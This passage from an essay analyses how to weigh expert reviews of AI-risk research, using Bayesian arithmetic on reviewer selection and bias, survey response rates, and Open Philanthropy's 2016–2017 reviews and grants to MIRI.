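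Hanson is writing about what outsiders should believe. An insider who can see that an objection fails doesn't have to accept it just because most unorthodox groups are wrong. The fourth excuse also contains a reasonable demand that critics read the work, since those who haven't can't tell anyone much about it. The demand becomes an excuse when it grows after each rejection. Two weeks is a fair requirement if MIRI sets it in advance and doesn't ask for four weeks when the experts are still unconvinced.

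### Saying beforehand what would count

If weak objections should make MIRI more confident, strong ones must make it less confident. Yudkowsky had already written an essay about this rule, *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. For any hypothesis H and possible evidence E,

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

The left side is someone's confidence now. The right side is the average of what their confidence will be after they investigate, weighted by how likely they think each result is. Since the two sides are equal, nobody can reasonably expect an investigation to make them more confident on average.

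With the original figures and a starting confidence of 50%, the experts have only weak objections 40% of the time, and MIRI's confidence rises to 75%. In the other 60% of cases, they have at least one strong objection, and its confidence should fall to 33%. Its average confidence after a review is still 50%. But suppose MIRI responds to strong objections by saying that these were the wrong experts, and stays at 50%. The average is then 60%, so MIRI can expect holding a review to raise its confidence by ten percentage points.

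The error grows with repetition. If MIRI's case is unsound and ten separate panels review it, on average two will have only weak objections. If MIRI counts those two and discards the other eight, the odds it gives its case triple twice, and its confidence rises from 50% to 90%. If it counted all ten, its confidence would fall to about 3%.

Yudkowsky's example comes from the priest Friedrich Spee, who heard the confessions of condemned witches and described the reasoning of their accusers in 1631. The accusers held that a woman who had led an evil life was guilty, and that a woman who had led a good life was also guilty, because witches try to appear virtuous. Anyone who attended a single trial would hear only one of these arguments and might find it reasonable. Yudkowsky says this is why scientists write down their predictions before an experiment.

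A participant in the 2013 exchange similarly suspected that if the experts raised good objections, MIRI would in practice become more confident anyway, announcing that ten top experts had taken it seriously. Serious attention from experts may be evidence that a case deserves study, but the case can still be wrong. MIRI can't count both good and bad objections as evidence that it is right.

Strong objections matter no less when authors expect weak ones. Suppose that MIRI is 80% confident in its case and 95% sure that experts will raise only weak objections. If hearing only weak objections would raise its confidence to 82%, a strong objection must lower it to 42%, because the probability-weighted average of the two outcomes has to equal the current 80%. Authors who are very sure that critics will fail could therefore lose far more confidence from a strong objection than the little they could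 gain from weak ones.

Before a review begins, authors should write down what they would count as a strong objection and how much it would change their views. MIRI similarly recorded predictions before its 2016 review. Authors could say, for example, that an objection about machine understanding will count only if it identifies something dangerous that a machine without understanding could not do. They could also name the person who will decide whether their reply succeeds, and agree that any complaint about the experts' qualifications must come before the verdict.

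## How the choice of reviewers can make their verdict uninformative

Predictions written down before a review are of little use if the reviewers would have approved of anything. In 2013 a commenter called Shmi raised this problem in the LessWrong thread *How does MIRI Know it Has a Medium Probability of Success?* Shmi imagined a rich sponsor who would make a large donation if independent experts first found merit in MIRI's claims that AI might threaten humanity's survival within a hundred years and that MIRI had at least a few percent chance of preventing this. The sponsor would have to decide which experts to hire.

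Yudkowsky replied, "Damned if I know." In his experience, people who had spent much of their lives becoming experts on these questions tended to be sympathetic to MIRI's claims, while most others made up an answer on the spot and stuck with it.

Carl Shulman, then a research fellow at MIRI, thought a survey of leading AI researchers already gave some support to the claim about danger. But he said that no group chosen by "non-gerrymandered criteria" would conclude that MIRI had a few percent chance of saving the world. He meant that only a panel picked for its opinions would reach that verdict. If a credible panel did reach it, MIRI could take the verdict to Bill Gates, Warren Buffett or a national government and raise billions, and the sponsor's money would hardly matter.

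### Five endorsements from different panels

A reviewer whom the sponsor picks without regard to opinion might endorse 70% of sound work and 30% of unsound work, so their endorsement would have a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or 2.33. A sympathetic reviewer might endorse 95% of sound work and 90% of unsound work, which gives a ratio of only 1.06. A hostile reviewer might endorse 10% of sound work and 5% of unsound work, which gives a ratio of 2.

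If five reviewers judge independently, the sponsor can multiply their ratios. The table shows where this leaves a sponsor who began at 50%.

| | Unselected | Sympathetic | Hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of an endorsement | 2.33 | 1.06 | 2 |
| Likelihood ratio of a rejection | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Confidence after five endorsements | 98.6% | 57% | 97% |
| Confidence after five rejections | 1.4% | 3% | 43% |

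Five endorsements from unselected reviewers would make the sponsor nearly certain, while five from sympathetic reviewers would raise the sponsor's confidence by seven percentage points. Five rejections from a hostile panel are equally weak evidence against the work. The sponsor would learn no more from rejections by Yudkowsky's improvisers than MIRI learned from Kelly's hasty dismissal.

The problem with the sympathetic reviewer is that they endorse 90% of unsound work. Someone who endorsed 95% of sound work and only 10% of unsound work would like most of what MIRI got right and still be an excellent reviewer, because they would be 9.5 times as likely to endorse sound work as unsound work.

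An outsider usually can't tell what kind of panel they are looking at. If the sponsor thinks the five reviewers are equally likely to be unselected or sympathetic, we might expect unanimous endorsement to leave the sponsor about midway between 57% and 98.6%. But the likelihood ratio is

(0.7⁵ + 0.95⁵) / (0.3⁵ + 0.9⁵) ≈ 1.59

and the sponsor ends at 61%. Sympathetic panels agree to praise things much more often than unselected ones do, so the unanimous praise also raises the probability that this panel is sympathetic, from 50% to 89%. Shulman's remark about gerrymandering relies on the same reasoning. When a panel gives a verdict that a fairly chosen one would almost never give, readers should ask how somebody chose it.

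Yudkowsky was more worried about hostile panels. Shulman had suggested that AI researchers could compare the output of MIRI's workshops with that of people with similar or better credentials, as far as possible without knowing whose work they were reading. Yudkowsky called evaluation by academics a terrible test for any idea that lacks overwhelming evidence. He said that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and molecular nanotechnology would fail it, for example. Shulman answered that a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences had called molecular nanotechnology possible and had found no decisive argument against it. If academics rejected every strange idea, MIRI would learn nothing from their rejection of its work, but the nanotechnology panel did not reject the strange idea it reviewed. Hiding the names would also have kept the judges' feelings about MIRI from affecting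 their verdict, though their feelings about the subject still could have.

### When a biased reviewer is worth hiring

A sympathetic reviewer's rejection is much more informative than their endorsement. On the figures above, an endorsement raises a sponsor's confidence from 50% to 51%, while a rejection lowers it to 33%.

Political scientists have studied this in the advice leaders receive. Calvert (1985), in *The value of biased information*, showed that a rational decision maker with imperfect advisers should sometimes prefer one who shares the decision maker's leaning, even if that adviser is no easier to consult. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applied the idea to foreign policy. By making an unexpected recommendation, a biased adviser can warn a leader of a policy's bad consequences in a way that a neutral adviser cannot.

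Suppose a donor is 80% confident that a report is sound and will fund the project if that figure stays above 50%. An unselected reviewer's rejection would lower it to 63%, so the donor would fund the project whatever the reviewer said, and the review would be a waste of money. Suppose the donor instead hires a sympathiser who rejects 1% of sound reports and 10% of unsound ones. Because this reviewer is ten times as likely to reject an unsound report as a sound one, a rejection would lower the donor's confidence to 29%, which is enough to stop the grant.

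However, this sympathiser seldom rejects anything. Out of 1,000 such reports, 200 of which are unsound, the sympathiser would stop 20 unsound ones and 8 sound ones. With two unselected reviewers, the donor could withhold the money only when both rejected the report, which would stop 98 unsound reports and 72 sound ones. If the donor minds both kinds of mistake equally, the two unselected reviewers are the better choice. The sympathetic reviewer in the table would be no use to this donor, because that reviewer's rejection would lower the donor's confidence in the report only to 67%. Calvert's result is therefore a reason to value sympathetic reviewers who almost never reject good work, but many sympathetic reviewers reject it more often than that.

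Shulman himself came close to being such a friend. He worked for MIRI and said he was glad it existed, but he also said that a "medium probability" of it making the difference was a big overestimate. Readers could learn more from his doubt than from the same doubt in someone who had always disliked the project.

Reviewers also have to report what they find. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult a well-informed but biased adviser, a less informed one who shares the leader's aims, or both. The leader sometimes does better by dropping the like-minded adviser, because this keeps the better-informed one truthful. Adding a reviewer who shares the sponsor's aims may therefore make the best-informed reviewer on a panel less candid.

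### Reviewers who repeat one another

The sponsor could multiply the five ratios only because the reviewers judged independently. Goldman's point that extra experts add nothing if they merely repeat others comes from looking at what happens when they don't. If reviewers X and Y both endorse a report, the combined likelihood ratio is

[P(X endorses | sound) / P(X endorses | unsound)] × [P(Y endorses | X endorses, sound) / P(Y endorses | X endorses, unsound)]

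If Y is a blind follower of X, both probabilities in the second bracket are 1, and Y's endorsement changes nothing. The same is true if Y goes along with X 80% of the time whether or not the report is sound, because the two probabilities are still equal and cancel. Y's endorsement adds something only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

Goldman describes two ways in which a second person's agreement with a first can add evidence. The second person might have separate evidence, as another eyewitness does, or might listen to the first person's reasons and look for problems the first person missed. Reviewers of most arguments about future AI have no such separate evidence, so an additional reviewer is useful mainly for checking the reasoning again. Reviewers who read one another's verdicts before doing their own checking may not provide that additional check.

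Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's principle is not generally true and that Goldman's formal argument rests on an illegitimate assumption. Followers may, for instance, have chosen their leader carefully. If ten people defer to X because each checked X's past work and found it reliable, a stranger who learns of their deference has a reason to trust X. But they have vouched only for X's reliability, so a sponsor who already knows X's record learns little from their deference.

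Shared training can make reviewers repeat one another without anyone intending it. For example, five unselected reviewers might have had the same teacher. They judge independently on half of all reports, and on the other half they all give the verdict their teacher would have given. If the teacher is as accurate as each of them, each reviewer still endorses 70% of sound work and 30% of unsound work, so nothing looks wrong with any of them individually. But five endorsements raise the sponsor's confidence that a report is sound from 50% to only 74%, whereas one endorsement would raise it to 70% and five from independent reviewers would raise it to 98.6%.

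Shared funding can have the same effect. If five reviewers all hope for grants from the foundation that paid for a report, they have the same reason to be kind to it. Funding may also affect the questions reviewers answer. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers, had received money from Effective Altruism Funds, and that some researchers thought the effective altruism movement might have influenced how the survey framed its questions about existential risk. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answered that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. If the framing did bias the answers, it would have biased thousands of them in the same direction, and a larger sample would not correct this.

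### Where selection enters

A panel can be one-sided even if nobody intends it, because people's views affect what they choose to study. Someone who thinks human-level AI is centuries away has little reason to spend a career on its dangers, and Norvig gave roughly this explanation for not thinking much about them. A sponsor who invites only specialists in AI risk therefore excludes most people who share that view.

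The survey that Shulman mentioned, which Müller and Bostrom later published in full in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), shows how the invitation list affects the results. In 2012 and 2013 they put the same questions to four groups. In one question, they asked people to assume that machines would eventually be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, and to estimate how this would turn out for humanity in the long run.

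| Group | Replies | Average probability of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 6% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 8% |

The average probability of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31% over all four groups, and Müller and Bostrom reported this as the view of "the experts". Among the most cited authors alone, it was 21%. The overall figure was higher because 115 of the 170 replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted. The result therefore depended on who was invited, even if everyone answered honestly.

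Some of the people invited decline. Only 29 of the 100 most cited authors replied, and Shulman, who cited the result, warned that someone should check it for response bias. The average for all 100 would have been about 2% if the other 71 had all put the probability of catastrophe at zero, and about 24% if they had all put it at 30%.

At least one refusal had to do with opinion. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a well-known critic of AI and a keynote speaker at the philosophy conference, called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom had asked the most cited authors to reply "even (or especially)" if they thought the exercise misguided. They then chose at random 17 who had not replied and pressed them by personal email. Two answered, and both expected capable machines sooner than their group typically did. This is slightly reassuring about the forecasts of when such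 machines will arrive, but the other fifteen still did not reply, and their views may have been the closest to Dreyfus's.

Later surveys tried to stop people's opinions from affecting whether they replied. The invitation for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) did not mention the survey's content, and 21% of those invited responded. The researchers compared 406 respondents with 399 non-respondents and ruled out a large bias from the characteristics they measured, but not from others. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) had a response rate of 20%. Its respondents had published less influential work on average than non-respondents, and more of them were academics. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) had a response rate of 15%. Its invitations also gave few hints of the content, and the researchers found no sign of a large bias when they checked.

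A sponsor can't use this method, because reviewers have to know what they are agreeing to review. A review also takes days or weeks, while a survey takes minutes, so only people who care about the subject are likely to accept.

The Transmitter's *Lack of reviewers threatens robustness of neuroscience literature* estimates how easily a group that is unusually willing to review could dominate ordinary peer review. Editors at major neuroscience journals reported that people accept between 20% and 50% of requests to review. If most scientists accept one request in five and a group with strong opinions accepts every one, that group needs to be only 16% of the field to make up the majority of reviewers on half of all papers. If the other scientists accept half of their requests, the group needs to be about a third of the field. The group may be for or against the work. In AI risk, it could be people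 who fear the technology or people who are tired of hearing about the danger.

Reviewers can also give up partway. Dropout was hardly a problem for the survey behind *Thousands of AI Authors*. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, and the median probability of human extinction would still have been 5% even if all the dropouts had been the least worried people. A long review could lose many more. If ten sympathisers and ten sceptics start reading several hundred pages, and nine sympathisers but only three sceptics finish, three-quarters of the remaining panel is sympathetic. Hanson describes the same process when he complains about critics who lack the patience to finish a theory they doubt.

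Finally, the choice of which reviews to publish can mislead readers. Suppose an organisation commissions ten unselected reviewers, receives five endorsements and five rejections, and publishes only the endorsements. A reader who doesn't know about the rejections will raise their confidence in the research from 50% to 98.6%. The ten verdicts together have a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, so the reader's confidence should have stayed at 50%. Readers therefore need to know how many reviews the organisation commissioned as well as what the published ones say.

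### Why people who know the literature are more worried

Yudkowsky observes that experts on AI risk tend to be sympathetic. This creates the hardest problem for a sponsor choosing reviewers, because if studying the subject makes people sympathetic, excluding sympathisers also excludes those who understand it.

Field's survey gives some idea of how closely knowing the literature is connected with worrying about AI, though it could not show which leads to the other. Most of the 1,090 people whom Field emailed had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Among respondents who knew the idea of scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Among those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41%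 of the rest. The correlation between knowing that idea and believing that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23. Familiarity would then account for about 5% of the variation in people's answers, so there could still be many knowledgeable sceptics and many worried people who have read very little.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it. That is possible, but the handful of safety researchers in the sample could have produced much of the correlation between familiarity and concern, since they both knew the terms and worried far more than anyone else. Leaving them out would show whether the correlation holds among the academics. Non-response could also make knowledge and worry look more closely connected than they are, if sceptics who know the literature well are especially tired of questionnaires about it.

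One part of the survey did separate the effect of reading from the choice to read, because Field randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts and asked for their opinions before and after. The texts were an explanation of alignment by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology by Bill Joy, a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and, for comparison, a magazine article that avoided existential risk. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

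This counts against the idea that brief exposure to the arguments is enough to persuade experts, but it provides little evidence about what months of study would do. The reading took less than five minutes, and only 87 people reached the last third of the survey, or about 22 for each text if they were evenly split.

A survey of people who have finished studying AI risk, however large, can't show whether they are worried because the arguments persuaded them or because unworried people stopped early. For example, 100 researchers might begin reading about AI risk, 30 of them already worried. If all of them finish and the arguments persuade 20 more, 50 of the 100 finishers are worried. If the arguments persuade nobody but 40 of the unworried researchers lose interest and stop, 30 of the 60 finishers are worried, which is also half. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to ask all 100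 for their opinions at the start and again later, including those who stopped.

A stronger test would be to pay randomly chosen machine learning researchers to study the literature for several weeks and pay a similar group to study something else. If the first group became more worried and few people dropped out, the reading would be the likely cause.

Even that would not show that the arguments are good, since bad arguments can persuade people too, as Alexander found with ancient history. A sponsor needs to know whether study makes reviewers better at telling sound work from unsound work. Researchers could measure this by giving both groups a set of arguments about AI risk, some with a serious mistake deliberately added. If the people who had studied AI risk accepted 95% of the sound arguments and 90% of the faulty ones, the ratio of the two rates would be 1.06, the same as the sympathetic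 reviewer's. If they accepted 95% and 20%, the ratio would be 4.75, and the sponsor should hire them even if they had become very worried about AI risk.

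## How much subject knowledge a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs skill in a discipline to check a theorem, and knowledge of the problem the theorem is meant to help solve to judge whether it would make an advanced AI safer. Few people have both the skill and the knowledge.

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish two levels of expertise in a field. Contributory experts can do the field's work, such as proving new results. Interactional experts can't do the work, but they have spent enough time with those who do to discuss it competently. Collins himself reached this level in gravitational wave physics. A mathematician can be a contributory expert in probability theory but unable to discuss AI risk competently.

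In its 2016 review of MIRI, Open Philanthropy gave the same papers to people with very different knowledge, but did not measure how accurate these reviewers were.

### The 2016 review of MIRI

MIRI was then spending about $2 million a year, and most of its research was part of Agent Foundations, a mathematical study of how an ideal AI would reason and make decisions. Open Philanthropy found this work unusually hard to assess because it did not always fall within an academic subfield. It asked MIRI to choose five particularly noteworthy papers or results from the previous 18 months.

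Open Philanthropy also asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff, since a larger grant would pay for more people like them. Another advantage was avoiding older work that MIRI might have done with Paul Christiano, who was by then one of the foundation's technical advisers.

Four of the five results were about logical uncertainty, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove or disprove. For example, someone who hasn't calculated the trillionth digit of pi should think it as likely to be a 3 as a 5, even though the digit is already fixed. The fifth was about getting a theorem-proving program to reason reliably about computations like its own.

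The four technical advisers were Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, and two of them reviewed each of the four results MIRI had written up. Open Philanthropy also hired seven computer science professors and one graduate student. It could find only one academic with the right background for the theorem-proving paper. No academic saw the last result, later called logical induction, because it was confidential and not yet written up. MIRI presented it to Christiano and to Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and how it was supposed to make AI safer.

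Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, gave the two groups different questions. His email to MIRI appears in Soares (2016), *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*, a reply by MIRI's executive director. Beckstead asked the academics whether the arguments were reasonable and the results new, how hard the results were to get, and what they added to scientific understanding. He did not ask them about AI risk. He asked the advisers how far the results advanced MIRI's agenda, leaving aside whether the agenda was good, and then to what extent further work of this kind would reduce the risk.

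Most reviewers in both groups found the papers technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The theorem-proving paper was an exception, because its academic reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have done the work. With the advisers' help, Open Philanthropy compared the whole output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers thought a supervised student would have done substantially more.

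The advisers generally doubted that solving MIRI's research problems was crucial for safety. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the method behind today's AI systems, produced transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy called its low opinion of the agenda's usefulness "particularly tentative".

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000. It had considered giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. Its reasons for giving anything included doubts about its own assessment, MIRI's early work in describing the problem of giving AI the right goals, and the time MIRI's staff had spent on the review.

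### What each kind of reviewer noticed

One academic who reviewed *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* found several problems in a proof that its main theorem depended on. The reviewer could not confirm the theorem but thought the proof could be repaired with considerable effort. Soares admitted that the proof was "a bit lax", and MIRI published clarifications. The reviewer needed skill in probability to find these problems, but did not need an opinion about AI risk.

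The same reviewer asked why MIRI had not used a standard method that gives more weight to predictors with better records. Soares answered that the paper contained an example built to show this method fails. The reviewer also thought that a realistic learner would have more information about each computation than MIRI allowed. MIRI had chosen this restriction because it wanted a general account of how to predict computations and had little interest in a practical algorithm.

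MIRI valued *Asymptotic Convergence* mainly for its connection with *Inductive Coherence*, another of the five papers. *Inductive Coherence* gave a way to assign probabilities that respect logical relations, so that the probabilities of claims known to exclude each other never add up to more than 1. *Asymptotic Convergence* gave a way to respect observed patterns, such as the frequencies of digits. According to Soares, neither algorithm was very interesting on its own, but the simplest ways of achieving the two aims turned out to conflict, and attempts to combine their advantages led to logical induction. Soares had counted the two papers as a single result. A reviewer who received only one of them and had to judge its difficulty would probably have missed what MIRI found interesting.

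The advisers remained unconvinced even after they understood the problem better. One argued that real AI systems would rely on rules of thumb and so would not run into the logical obstacles that MIRI studied. Soares replied that a rule of thumb that approximates a failing method will probably fail too. He traced most of the disagreement to two other beliefs. MIRI was more pessimistic than the advisers about making AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of AI came first. Checking proofs would not settle either belief. Ten years later the leading systems are still products of deep learning, which counts against MIRI's hope of changing the field's direction but doesn't show that its pessimism was wrong.

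### MIRI's predictions

Beckstead asked MIRI to predict the reviews before they came in. Soares replied with rough probabilities that the academics would call each paper good, "meh" or bad.

| Paper | Good | Meh | Bad | How reviewers received it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Not impressed, though one academic liked the general area |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 8% | 57% | 35% | One academic could not confirm the main proof, another found little that was new |
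| *Optimal Predictors* (unfinished draft) | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed |
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (theorem proving) | 10% | 65% | 25% | Impressive, according to its one academic reviewer |

Soares's predictions were fairly accurate for the first three papers and too pessimistic for the last. He also wrote that he would be quite surprised if anyone called the *Asymptotic Convergence* result incorrect, but one reviewer came close to doing so.

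According to Open Philanthropy, MIRI predicted more generally that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without much more discussion than they had time for, and that this would probably be true whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress. If reviewers were exactly as likely to be disappointed in both cases, their disappointment had a likelihood ratio of 1, and Open Philanthropy should have ignored it.

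The probabilities in the table don't show that a good review was equally likely whether or not MIRI had made real progress, because Soares gave only one probability for each paper. A funder needs a separate probability for each case. Still, the single figure limits how much a poor review should lower a funder's confidence. Suppose a funder accepts Soares's 8% for *Asymptotic Convergence* and thinks it equally likely that MIRI had or hadn't made progress. The two probabilities must then average 8%, so the chance of a good review given real progress can be at most 16%. Even at 16%, learning only that the review was not good has a likelihood ratio of 0.84/1 and lowers the funder's confidence that MIRI made progress from 50% to 46%.

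Soares had also suggested reviewing a result that solved a problem in game theory, and put its chance of a good review at 40% or more. By the same reasoning, a disappointing review of that paper could have lowered the funder's confidence to as little as 17%. Soares later said that Open Philanthropy did not review it because it did not meet other criteria. If the aim was to find out whether MIRI could do impressive technical work, those criteria ruled out one of the best tests.

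Writing the predictions down in advance protects MIRI from the suspicion that it invented an excuse after reading the reviews. It is a much weaker defence of the research, because a group whose work was poor would also expect poor reviews and could have sent the same email. The predictions could expose a fault in the test only if MIRI had an independent reason to think that these reviewers would fail to recognise progress.

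Before the review, Yudkowsky said he expected the techniques that eventually make AI safe to have very simple cores. Reviewers who had not struggled with the problem for years would think they could have come up with these ideas themselves. He saw difficult proofs as a sign that MIRI was still confused. On this view, asking academics how hard a result was to get could penalise the best work. But trivial work also looks simple, and a funder cannot use Yudkowsky's argument to tell it from a deep idea.

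Beckstead had also invited MIRI to say if the exercise was a waste of time and to propose something better. Open Philanthropy considered the objection and saw no compelling alternative beyond the long conversations it was already having with MIRI and other researchers. A funder in that position can reasonably run a weak test if it gives the result little weight.

### The adviser who knew the problem best

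Of the four advisers, Christiano had thought about these topics the longest, and he tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand the problem more deeply and see better how MIRI's research could help. If so, the other reviewers were too harsh because they knew too little, and they would have thought better of the work after spending more time on the subject.

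Alternatively, Christiano may have spent years on these topics because he already found this kind of research promising. He had also worked with MIRI, so he may have been friendlier to it than the other reviewers were. Praise from a sympathetic reviewer can be very weak evidence that the work is good, because such a reviewer may be almost as likely to praise bad work.

Christiano had not consistently supported MIRI, though. His objections in 2012 had led it to reopen the question of how fast AI would improve itself. An anonymous adviser also cited his view to support doubts that MIRI's logical obstacles would affect practical AI. Because Christiano could reject MIRI's arguments, his relative optimism is more informative than a consistent supporter's would be.

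Dewey's case counts against the idea that knowledge leads to approval. He had worked with MIRI and had a background in alignment research at the Future of Humanity Institute, but he was still unconvinced after 100 hours. With one knowledgeable person on each side, the review can't show whether knowing more about the problem makes reviewers more favorable to MIRI.

### Was it a fair hearing?

Gregory Lewis, a critic of MIRI within the effective altruism movement, argued online in late 2016 that the review was as fair as MIRI could hope for. Two of the people involved had worked with MIRI, one had spent 100 hours on its agenda, and experts in the relevant fields had read the papers. Lewis thought that "MIRI barking up the wrong tree" explained the result better than a failure to understand the research. He wrote that if even Dewey could not see the value of the research, MIRI was beginning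 to look "more like a mystical tradition than a research group". He found the comparison with a graduate student harsh, however, because the papers were not a fair sample of MIRI's output.

Soares conceded that the two papers on logical uncertainty were technically unimpressive, and said that the proof in one had taken less than a week. He thought the achievement was noticing that the two natural approaches conflicted. Lewis replied that MIRI should have sent the papers that would look best to academics, since people doubted the quality of its work. Soares explained that he had misjudged how Open Philanthropy would use the papers. When he predicted poor reviews, he meant that these papers were weak evidence of MIRI's technical ability. He believed Open Philanthropy took him to mean that the academics' opinions were weak evidence but the advisers' were not.

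Soares also blamed himself for much of the trouble with Dewey. Early on, they discussed which specific failures an AI would suffer if its designers didn't understand logical uncertainty. Soares tried to answer instead of explaining that MIRI did not choose its problems that way. Midway through the review, Dewey wrote down what he had understood, and Soares discovered many misunderstandings. Hours of study are therefore a poor measure of a reviewer's knowledge. A funder could ask reviewers for an early summary of the work and have the authors correct it before anyone gives a verdict.

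Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician by training who donated to MIRI that year, objected to the graduate student comparison for another reason. He thought the review focused on how hard the theorems were to prove and undervalued theory-building, the work of turning vague worries into precise questions. The answer may be easy once someone has found the right question. He said he would have been ecstatic if he had told a bright student to work on AI safety, left them alone for one to three years and received something like MIRI's output.

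Steinhardt, one of the reviewers, answered that he and others cared a great deal about theory-building. As evidence, he quoted an academic who had asked why the properties defined in *Inductive Coherence* were the right ones to want, and who complained that the paper ignored how much computation was needed despite claiming to be about limited reasoners. Cotton-Barratt accepted that the review had been significantly concerned with theory. He now attributed the difference to how each side treated MIRI's failure to explain itself. He was inclined to give MIRI the benefit of the doubt, partly because its staff had once failed to convince him that decision theory mattered for AI safety, then succeeded more than a year later. Open Philanthropy was more inclined to suspect that there was little to explain.

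Anna Salamon, a member of MIRI's board, doubted that anyone could yet have met the standard Open Philanthropy wanted. She described research as moving from a glimmer in one person's mind, to an intuition shared with a few colleagues, to work that a field finds interesting but can't agree about, and finally to work whose value the field recognises. She thought nothing in AI safety had reached the last stage. If so, well-informed reviewers would normally disagree about research in a young field, but they might disagree in the same way about research that led nowhere.

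In 2017, Dewey wrote that the academics' summaries of the work's aims and conclusions were mostly thoughtful and accurate. He therefore doubted that they disliked it because MIRI wrote in an unfamiliar style, since he would have expected cruder reviews from people who had failed to understand it. He acknowledged that experts seemed to have overlooked good work by MIRI in one case, its decision theory. The few philosophers he knew who had seriously studied it thought well of it, but it had won fewer supporters in the profession than he would have expected. He knew of no similar group of careful readers who admired the Agent Foundations work he had reviewed, and he put the chance that it would be very helpful at around 10%.

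Accurate summaries are good evidence that the academics understood the papers, but weaker evidence about the agenda as a whole, which Beckstead had not asked them to judge.

### The 2017 grant and the lost bet

Lewis bet Carl Shulman $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI would not be more favourable about its research. The loser would give the money to a charity of the winner's choice.

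In October 2017 Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2017) attributes the increase largely to a very positive review of logical induction by an unnamed machine learning researcher. The reviewer was interested in AI safety, and at least one of the foundation's close advisers and the machine learning community generally considered them outstanding. Open Philanthropy had previously found nobody who fit this description to a comparable extent and was as excited about MIRI's technical research. It had also made more grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large grant would look like a special endorsement.

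Lewis paid up, and Shulman chose MIRI as the charity.

The new reviewer had the combination of knowledge that was hard to find in 2016. But people interested in AI safety can be more sympathetic to the work as well as better able to understand it, and how much one enthusiastic review shows depends on how many people Open Philanthropy had asked. If each suitable researcher had a 10% chance of loving a result of little value, a funder who consulted ten of them would find at least one enthusiast 65% of the time. The new review also doesn't contradict the academics' reviews, since none of the academics had seen logical induction.

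One reviewer's enthusiasm can be a good reason to fund unusual research even when many others doubt it. Open Philanthropy wrote that most of its advisers' opinions and arguments still left it sceptical of MIRI's research, but that the case for the research having a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable had become "much more robust". A donor looking for a small chance of a very large benefit should give more weight to one excellent judge's enthusiasm than a journal editor would.

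Outsiders had little information to check that judgement against. A reader who asked for the criteria behind the grant learned that Open Philanthropy had relied largely on the reviewer's reasoning, and that it didn't have permission to share that reasoning or the reviewer's name. Lewis's lost bet doesn't help outsiders much either, because it was about Open Philanthropy's opinion of MIRI, not whether the research would prove useful.

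They also cannot treat the size of later grants as a measure of the research's quality. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $2.65 million in 2019, although its view of the basic pros and cons had changed little, and MIRI (2020) announced a further $7.7 million, its largest grant to that date.

### How far competent judges agree

Disagreement over MIRI might be unusual, since its research was so unlike anyone else's. A newer paper, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), tested agreement on more conventional work. Ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 research proposals written by an AI model. Four researchers scored each proposal separately, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

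Before the discussions, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Discussion alone did not improve agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only among revised judgements in which the researcher reported strong confidence, and those made up fewer than a fifth of the comparisons.

The final set of 92 pairs leaves out most of the hard cases. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs where one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimated that other researchers would match these labels 77% of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, the figure was 83%.

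Low agreement doesn't have to mean that the judges know nothing. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better and that two researchers each pick it with probability p, independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 53% then corresponds to each researcher being right about 62% of the time, 68% to being right 80% of the time, and 77% to about 87%. These figures would be too high if the researchers shared mistaken assumptions, which is quite possible because all ten came from one fellowship programme and one research centre. The experiment can't reveal such mistakes, because it compares the researchers' judgements with one another and not with how the projects turned out.

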